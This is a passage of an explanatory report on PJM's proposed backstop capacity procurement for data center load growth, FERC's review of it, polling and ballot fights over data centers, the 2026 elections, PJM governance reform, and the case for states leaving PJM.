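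The total over 15 years would be about $20.8 billion. Some of that would replace what customers would otherwise have spent on capacity in regular auctions, so it isn't all an added cost.

After utilities lowered their forecasts, the Jefferies analysts thought the purchase could shrink to just 630 megawatts. At that size, it would cost at most about $128 million a year.

### Why FERC stopped it in September

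PJM planned to accept bids from 30 September to 21 October. On 29 September, FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission was mainly concerned about how PJM would divide the cost.

FERC ordered a "paper hearing", in which the parties argue in writing, on three parts of the plan: the division of costs, the rules for transmission owners that leave PJM, and the collateral suppliers must post. It also encouraged PJM to skip the hearing by filing a revised plan, according to Troutman Energy Report. PJM filed one on 29 October.

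In the July plan, PJM (2026) based each area's share of the cost on how much its load would grow between the summers of 2026 and 2028, using the January 2026 forecast for both years. The shares would stay fixed for 15 years.

Suppose two areas each expect 1,000 megawatts of growth, but most of the projects in one fall through, leaving 200 megawatts. Under the July plan, each area would still pay half the cost for 15 years. With updated numbers, the area with 200 megawatts would pay one-sixth.

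PJM now wants to measure large-load growth from the actual 2026 summer peak to the 2028/2029 forecast. Utilities would report their firm projects shortly before bidding opens. This method is fairer because it uses newer information and focuses on the customers who created the need, but projects can still fall through after PJM sets the shares.

The US Department of Energy argued in an unusual filing at FERC that tracking whether projects open, shrink or drop out could help assign the cost of new plants to the customers responsible for them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Tracking would help only if PJM or the states could then change who pays.

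A 15-year contract could outlast a utility's membership in PJM. If an area responsible for a fifth of the cost left after five years, customers elsewhere might have to cover its share for the remaining ten. Under the October filing, suppliers that leave remain responsible for their charges until the contracts end.

PJM wants suppliers to post collateral, either money or a guarantee, in case they fail to pay. If it asks for too little, one company's default could leave other members with the bill. If it asks for too much, small suppliers might have to tie up more money than they can afford. The October filing lowers the amount and changes the payment terms.

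*PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes other changes. PJM dropped a provision that let some municipal and cooperative utilities opt out. An area that wants to avoid the charge by reducing its peak demand would need a plan lasting at least five years. Developers would also have more time to correct faults in their bids.

If FERC approves the revised plan, PJM will accept bids from 1 to 28 March 2027, settle the final amount on 28 April and publish the results on 10 May. This returns the procurement to the month PJM first proposed, after an effort to move it up to September.

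The delay makes it harder to fill the gap on time. The 2028/2029 delivery year starts less than 13 months after the results, so only batteries and plant upgrades that are already well advanced are likely to be ready by then.

### Would data centers actually pay for it?

PJM's plan assigns the cost to areas and suppliers, not directly to data centers. Suppose an area owes $100 million a year and data centers account for 30 percent of its peak demand. If suppliers divide the charge by peak demand, as they do with ordinary capacity costs, data centers pay $30 million and everyone else pays $70 million. The split would be the same even if data centers were the only reason the area needed new supply.

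State regulators could assign the whole $100 million to the data centers. PJM told FERC that the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Such protection is easier where one utility supplies everybody. Where data centers buy from competing suppliers, regulators would need a charge that still applies when a data center changes supplier.

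Even perfect state rules would leave most of the cost shift in place. The procurement would cost at most about $1.4 billion a year, while the monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost to data centers. Charging data centers for the new supply would not refund any of the higher payments that existing plants receive. The new supply could reduce those payments in later auctions, but only if it grows faster than demand.

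### What each side has to lose

Data center companies have a good answer to the charge that other customers subsidize them. In the small-grid example, the data center pays for all the capacity it uses, and the extra money other customers pay goes to plant owners. Any new demand can raise the auction price, and a family that buys a heat pump isn't asked to compensate its neighbors. The Data Center Coalition says its members are committed to paying their full cost of service.

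That argument is a good objection to calling the price increase a subsidy, but existing customers still pay more. A company planning a 500-megawatt data center also knows about its demand years ahead and can sign a contract for a power plant, which a household installing a heat pump can't do.

Utilities face the most risk if data centers don't arrive. A utility or supplier could owe PJM money for 15 years even if its customer's contract ends sooner or the customer goes bankrupt. PJM's *Draft Minutes* (2026) record that seven utilities and cooperatives, including Dominion and Exelon, presented a joint alternative in June. Howland reports that the consulting firm ICF thinks the October changes reduce the risks for utilities. Long contracts with large minimum payments would reduce them further but give data centers less freedom to change their plans.

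Generators' main objection is that PJM would pay different prices for the same service. A megawatt from an old plant is as useful in a shortage as one from a new plant, but PJM would offer up to $555 for the new one while the collar holds the old one to about $325. If the new supply then lowers prices in the regular auction, some old plants could close, and customers would have paid to replace capacity they already had.

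This is a serious risk for plants that are barely covering their costs. It is a less convincing reason to pay all existing plants $555, since most would stay open for much less. PJM could limit the risk by watching retirements closely and offering contracts to individual plants that need expensive repairs. Developers of new plants, however, stand to gain from the long contracts.

Consumer advocates argue that households did not create the need for new supply, cannot avoid paying for it and will not share in the profits from the data centers. Advocates from Maryland, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Delaware presented their own version of the procurement in May, according to PJM's *Draft Minutes* (2026). Their case is strongest on the risk that projects never open, because a data center company knows far more about its plans than its neighbors do and can cancel them.

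The case for making data centers pay for their own supply is harder to apply to the price of existing plants. Customers have never had a right to keep buying from those plants at the old price, and a rule giving them that right would have to define which data centers count as new. But if data centers stay in PJM's regular auction, other customers will still pay more whenever supply is short, even if PJM charges data centers for every new plant.

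## How have the public and politicians responded?

Most Americans oppose having a data center near them, and in November 2026 voters chose to restrict data centers in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. Governors and federal officials have also criticized PJM, and FERC has threatened to change how the grid operator makes decisions. Much of the anger over data centers is about electricity bills, but people also object to their effects on water, land and neighborhoods.

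### What Gallup found

In a Gallup (2026) survey, 71 percent of U.S. adults opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence", including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, while 27 percent were in favor. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant in their area. Gallup interviewed 1,000 adults across the country by telephone from 2 to 18 March 2026, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points.

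Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 63 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats opposed local AI data centers. Opposition ranged from 63 percent in the West to 76 percent in the Midwest. The poll gives no separate figure for PJM's territory, which covers parts of the Midwest, South and East.

Gallup's survey may have made some people more likely to say they opposed data centers. It was part of a yearly series on the environment, and interviewers asked how much people worried about the environmental impact of AI data centers before asking whether they opposed them. The question about opposition also mentioned AI but not jobs or tax revenue.

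Later polls with different wording also found a lot of opposition. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed more than 3,200 adults, 65 percent of whom opposed a data center in their local area. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) tracked the same question over ten months, and Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) collected results from the November exit polls.

| Poll | Date | Where the data center would be | Opposed |
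|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO | January 2026 | Within three miles of home | 28% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | In their area | 71% |
| POLITICO | October 2026 | Within three miles of home | 50% |
| NBC News exit poll | November 2026 | In their community | 76% |
| CBS News exit poll | November 2026 | In their community | 76% |

The POLITICO figures are the best evidence that opposition grew, because they come from a single series of polls. The other polls used different questions, and the exit polls covered only voters.

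Few of these people were describing a data center they knew, since only 8 percent of Americans in a survey reported by Fortune (2026) were sure they lived near one.

### Do electricity prices drive the opposition?

The reasons people give for opposing data centers depend on how pollsters ask. In April, Gallup asked opponents on its web panel to explain their views in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. About a fifth raised economic concerns such as higher utility bills, and a similar share mentioned traffic, land use and other effects on local life. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise.

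Electricity bills rank higher when people choose their concerns from a list. In late October, TrueDot.ai polled 1,952 registered voters in a survey funded by OpenAI. Lundry reports that higher electricity bills were the top concern at 23 percent, ahead of harm from AI and strain on the grid at 15 percent each, and water use at 13 percent. Climate Power (2026), an advocacy group, showed people random pairs of concerns and asked which was bigger. Respondents picked utility costs 64 percent of the time.

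In Gallup's March survey, opposition to local data centers was more closely tied to worry about the environment than to worry about energy. Among people worried about the quality of the environment, 78 percent opposed a local data center, compared with 52 percent of those who weren't worried. For worry about the cost and availability of energy, the figures were 73 and 65 percent. This doesn't prove that environmental concern causes the opposition, since people who worry about the environment may differ in other ways, including their politics.

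Stockton University polled voters in New Jersey, a PJM state, about data centers. Voters split 40 percent to 40 percent on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town.

PJM buys capacity for the whole region, so a data center in the next town affects a household's capacity charge about as much as one down the road. If people were thinking only about that charge, they shouldn't be much more opposed to a data center in their town than to one elsewhere in their state. Noise, land and water are more likely to explain the added opposition to local data centers. But many people may not know how the auction works and may expect a local data center to raise local bills, as 76 percent of Texas voters did in a University of Houston poll.

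Electricity costs are probably the most common single worry about data centers, at least when pollsters mention costs, but they don't account for most of the opposition. A data center that paid for all its own power would still face much of it.

### Local fights in PJM states

Lundry tracked every local data center measure on the ballot on 3 November 2026 and counted 47 in ten states, including 21 in Ohio, which is in PJM. Newsweek counted 41, also in ten states (Edwards 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). The counts may differ because Lundry and Newsweek treated towns with several votes differently.

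These Ohio cases come from Lundry's count:

| Place | What voters approved or rejected | Vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmington | Rejected four rezonings covering about 546 acres | About 80% |
| Ashville | Rejected a village deal with the developer EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant | About 80% |
| Perry | Required a very large data center to post a bond before seeking a tax break | 87% |
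| Grove City | Required a public vote on big developments | 55% |
| Sprigg Township | Adopted zoning, to gain a say over a data center planned at an old power plant | 53% |

Wilmington residents voted down the rezonings even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. In Ashville, the project included a gas plant and still lost heavily. Building new generation with a data center may help with PJM's shortage, but neighbors can object to the power plant as well as the data center.

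The score of 46 out of 47 overstates public unity, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. The wording also mattered. The restrictive side averaged 79 percent of the vote on specific projects, but only 51 percent on procedural rules that never mentioned data centers.

Opponents have also won in court. In August 2025, a judge in Prince William County, Virginia, voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a planned data center campus of about 2,000 acres, because the county had not given proper notice of the public hearing. The developers appealed.

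Other places have welcomed data centers partly for the tax revenue. In nearby Loudoun County, which contains most of Data Center Alley, taxes on data centers pay for a large share of the county's budget. Even there, the county board voted in 2025 to stop approving new data centers automatically on land zoned for them. Among supporters of local data centers in Gallup's poll, 55 percent mentioned jobs as a reason and 13 percent mentioned tax revenue.

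Local bans are a poor way to lower PJM's prices. If Wilmington turns away a 500-megawatt data center and the developer builds it in Indiana or Virginia, PJM may still need as much capacity. Wilmington avoids the noise and keeps its farmland, but its residents still pay the higher capacity price and receive none of the tax revenue. A ban would help with prices only if the project left PJM, or if so many towns refused data centers that developers built much less.

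### The 2025 governors' races

Democrats won the governor's races in New Jersey and Virginia by more than ten points in November 2025, five months after the first large increase in capacity prices reached many bills. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill had promised to declare a state of emergency over utility costs and freeze rates. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger had said data centers should pay their fair share of electricity costs.

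Their victories showed that a candidate could campaign on power prices and win, but the issue may not have decided either race. The president's party usually does badly in these two elections, and voters had many other reasons to choose a Democrat.

### The November 2026 midterms

By the midterms, data centers had become a national campaign issue. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned them, and Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

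Democrats won control of Congress. In PJM's territory, they also took the governorship of Ohio and full control of Pennsylvania's state government. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race by about five points after running ads that called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio".

Data Center Watch, a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs, reviewed 34 winning candidates for governor across the country and found that 32 supported tougher rules and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. In Pennsylvania, Democrats who won Republican seats in the legislature say that regulating data centers will be a priority in 2027, as Rizzo (2026) reports in *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office. What Comes Next?* The Data Center Coalition warned that communities could lose tax revenue if the winners keep their promises.

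It is much less clear how many votes the issue changed. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the AP's voter poll, about a quarter called AI data centers crucial. But only 3 percent of voters in the TrueDot survey named data centers as their most important issue.

TrueDot also tested the effect of wording by splitting its sample at random. It asked half the voters how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent said yes. The "how much" question makes it easy to say the issue had some influence, so the NBC figure probably overstates how many votes changed.

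Edwards cites a Newsweek analysis that the strongest supporters of data centers in Congress were the most likely to lose their seats. Their party could explain this as much as their support for data centers. If most of them were Republicans in competitive districts, many would have lost in a Democratic wave anyway.

Lundry argues that the election was about the cost of living, and that data centers were the part of it people could see and vote against. That is reasonable, since 89 percent of voters in the NBC poll called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. But the cost of living also includes groceries and rent, and none of these polls isolates the effect of electricity bills. The results show that voters want tighter rules on data centers, but not that they blame data centers for a particular share of their bills or prefer one of the plans for dividing the cost.

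The week after the election, FERC commissioner David LaCerte said that the way out of the "affordability mess" was to build more (Howland 2026, in *FERC’s LaCerte weighs in on midterms, PJM and utility monopolies*). Local opposition makes that harder because it also blocks power plants and transmission lines.

### Threats to leave PJM

Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's governor, threatened in January 2025 to pull the state out of PJM over electricity prices. Within weeks, PJM agreed to the price collar. He repeated the threat later that year, when he wanted states to have more say over PJM. He said Pennsylvania would "look to go it alone" if PJM could not change, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania leaving regional electricity grid is still on the table, Shapiro says*. At a conference in May 2026, an official from his office called PJM's current structure inadequate and argued for a greater voice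 for states, according to S&P Global's *States espouse need for increased role at PJM* (2026).

American Electric Power (AEP), which owns utilities in Ohio, Virginia and several other PJM states, is unhappy mainly with how slowly PJM connects new power plants. Its chief executive, Bill Fehrman, told investors on 5 May 2026 that AEP was considering whether to leave PJM, stay or adopt "alternative structures". Without action now, he expected to be having the same conversations in ten years, as quoted in T&D World's *AEP CEO Vents Frustration With PJM, Says Membership is Under Review*.

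Marshall reported that AEP plans to spend almost $80 billion on plants and power lines over five years, so the company stands to gain from faster connections. A governor who wants lower bills and a utility that wants to build more may both dislike PJM without agreeing on how to fix it.

The threats may work best as bargaining tools. Shapiro benefited from the price collar without Pennsylvania having to leave PJM, and WVTF (2026), a Virginia public radio station, raised the possibility that AEP's threat was a negotiating ploy.

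### How PJM's members can block a change

Laura Swett, FERC's chair, has suggested that PJM may be "too big to function". Much of the dispute concerns the power of PJM's members, who include the companies that buy and sell in its markets.

PJM members vote in five groups: transmission owners, generation owners, electric distributors, end-use customers and other suppliers. Each group's score is the share of its votes in favor, from 0 to 1, and a major proposal passes if the five scores add up to more than 3.335 (Altenburg, 2026, *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM*).

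Suppose three groups have 100 voting members each and the other two have 10 each. If everyone in the large groups votes yes and everyone in the small groups votes no, 94 percent of members support the proposal, but it fails because it scores only 3 out of 5. Any two groups can block a change this way. Customers, including the states' consumer advocates, have at most one of the five points.

PJM's board can still ask FERC to change a rule without the members' approval, but this is much harder for rules in the operating agreement, which covers how members vote and elect the board. If the members approve a change to that agreement, PJM has to show FERC only that the new rule is reasonable, and FERC must generally accept it even if it would have preferred something else. Without the members' approval, PJM first has to prove that the existing rule is unjust and unreasonable. In practice, this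 makes it hard to reduce the members' power without their consent.

PJM's governance system is older than many of its current responsibilities. RTOGov (2026), a group of academic researchers, told FERC that the system suited a largely technical organization, but that PJM's decisions about markets and planning now affect state policy.

### The July 2026 conference and what followed

On 23 July, FERC held a conference on how to reform PJM. Swett said PJM faced a "grave legitimacy crisis" and gave its members until the end of September to agree on credible reforms. Otherwise, FERC would use its full legal authority to impose them. Peter Lake, a White House energy official, said the administration would "not tolerate continued failure" (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton, 2026, *FERC warns PJM’s power market players against inaction*).

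A more independent board and a larger role for states seemed to have broad support at the conference (Howland 2026, *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September*). One option was to make the members' votes advisory. FERC arranged mediation in August, and PJM offered eight reforms meant to let it act faster and define the states' role more clearly (PJM Inside Lines 2026, *PJM Outlines Governance Reforms*).

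The governors' group, the PJM Governors' Collaborative, also asked for a "jump ball" rule, Latitude Media reported. Under the rule, state regulators who disagreed with PJM on a major issue could send FERC their own proposal alongside PJM's. FERC could then choose between the two, instead of having to accept PJM's version whenever it was reasonable.

In September, PJM's members considered three reform packages, from PJM, the consumer advocates and a group of members, and approved only the one from the group of members. State officials objected that it would give members new rights to file proposals on electricity supply, as well as control over the states' voice on the subject. Danielle Friel Otten, a Pennsylvania legislator, accused the members of "voting themselves veto power over the very decisions at issue".

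Members have legitimate reasons to keep some control, since they pay for PJM's mistakes and need stable rules to invest. But the vote is good evidence for Swett's complaint, because FERC had asked for a more independent PJM and the members chose the package that protected their influence.

FERC had not acted on the result by 2 November. That day, in *Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM* (2026), Consumers for Better Grid urged the commission to reject the members' package and require a formal role for states.

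It is uncertain how far FERC can go in changing PJM's governance. Peskoe (2026), in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM’s governance*, argues that FERC can change who has the right to file proposals and adjust the committee that nominates board members. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, takes a narrower view of FERC's powers in its *Statement on FERC techincal conference regarding PJM’s governance* and blames some of PJM's problems on too much federal interference. FERC has reason to be cautious, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that it could not replace the board of California's grid operator.

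Governance reform could speed up future decisions, but it would not have prevented the setbacks of autumn 2026, when FERC itself blocked most of connect and manage and delayed the backstop procurement.

### Would leaving PJM lower prices?

Pennsylvania can't withdraw from PJM itself, because states are not members. Seth Blumsack, a professor of energy policy, told WHYY that the legislature or the state utility commission would have to direct the utilities that own transmission lines to leave. FERC would have to approve the new arrangements. The utilities would also need a neighboring or new operator to run the grid, and a new way to make sure the state had enough power.

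Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities manage without a regional operator, and their *2025 RTO Membership Analysis* (2025) cites a "crisis of confidence" among PJM's states. But they own power plants, an arrangement that Kentucky's regulators prefer. Most of Pennsylvania's large utilities only deliver power, so outside PJM they would have to sign contracts with plant owners or build their own plants.

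The strongest argument for leaving PJM is that Pennsylvania produces much more electricity than it uses. Suppose a state has 40,000 megawatts of capacity and needs 32,000 (every number in this example is made up except PJM's price). With that surplus, it might pay $100 per megawatt-day on its own instead of PJM's $325. That would save its customers about $2.6 billion a year.

But the savings depend on how much power can leave the state, because plant owners could still sell to PJM. If the power lines can carry all 8,000 spare megawatts across the border, owners will sell them there for $325. The state will have no surplus left, and its own price will rise toward PJM's. If the lines can carry only 3,000 megawatts, the other 5,000 will stay in the state and its price will remain low, at least until some owners close their plants.

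Leaving would also bring new costs. PJM's states share backup plants, and their demand doesn't all peak at the same hour, so a state on its own would probably need a larger reserve. States that import a lot of power, such as Maryland and Virginia, would have even less to gain. Krawczyk reports in *Why states are threatening to leave PJM* that analysts think leaving could backfire and that states probably won't do it.

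Leaving PJM also would not bring quick relief. PJM has already bought capacity through May 2029, and a departing utility might still owe its share of those costs and of new power lines. Leaving earlier would have done little to limit the price increase in the winter of 2026. Most of that increase came from energy, and Pennsylvania's gas plants would have faced the same fuel prices during the storm whoever ran the grid.
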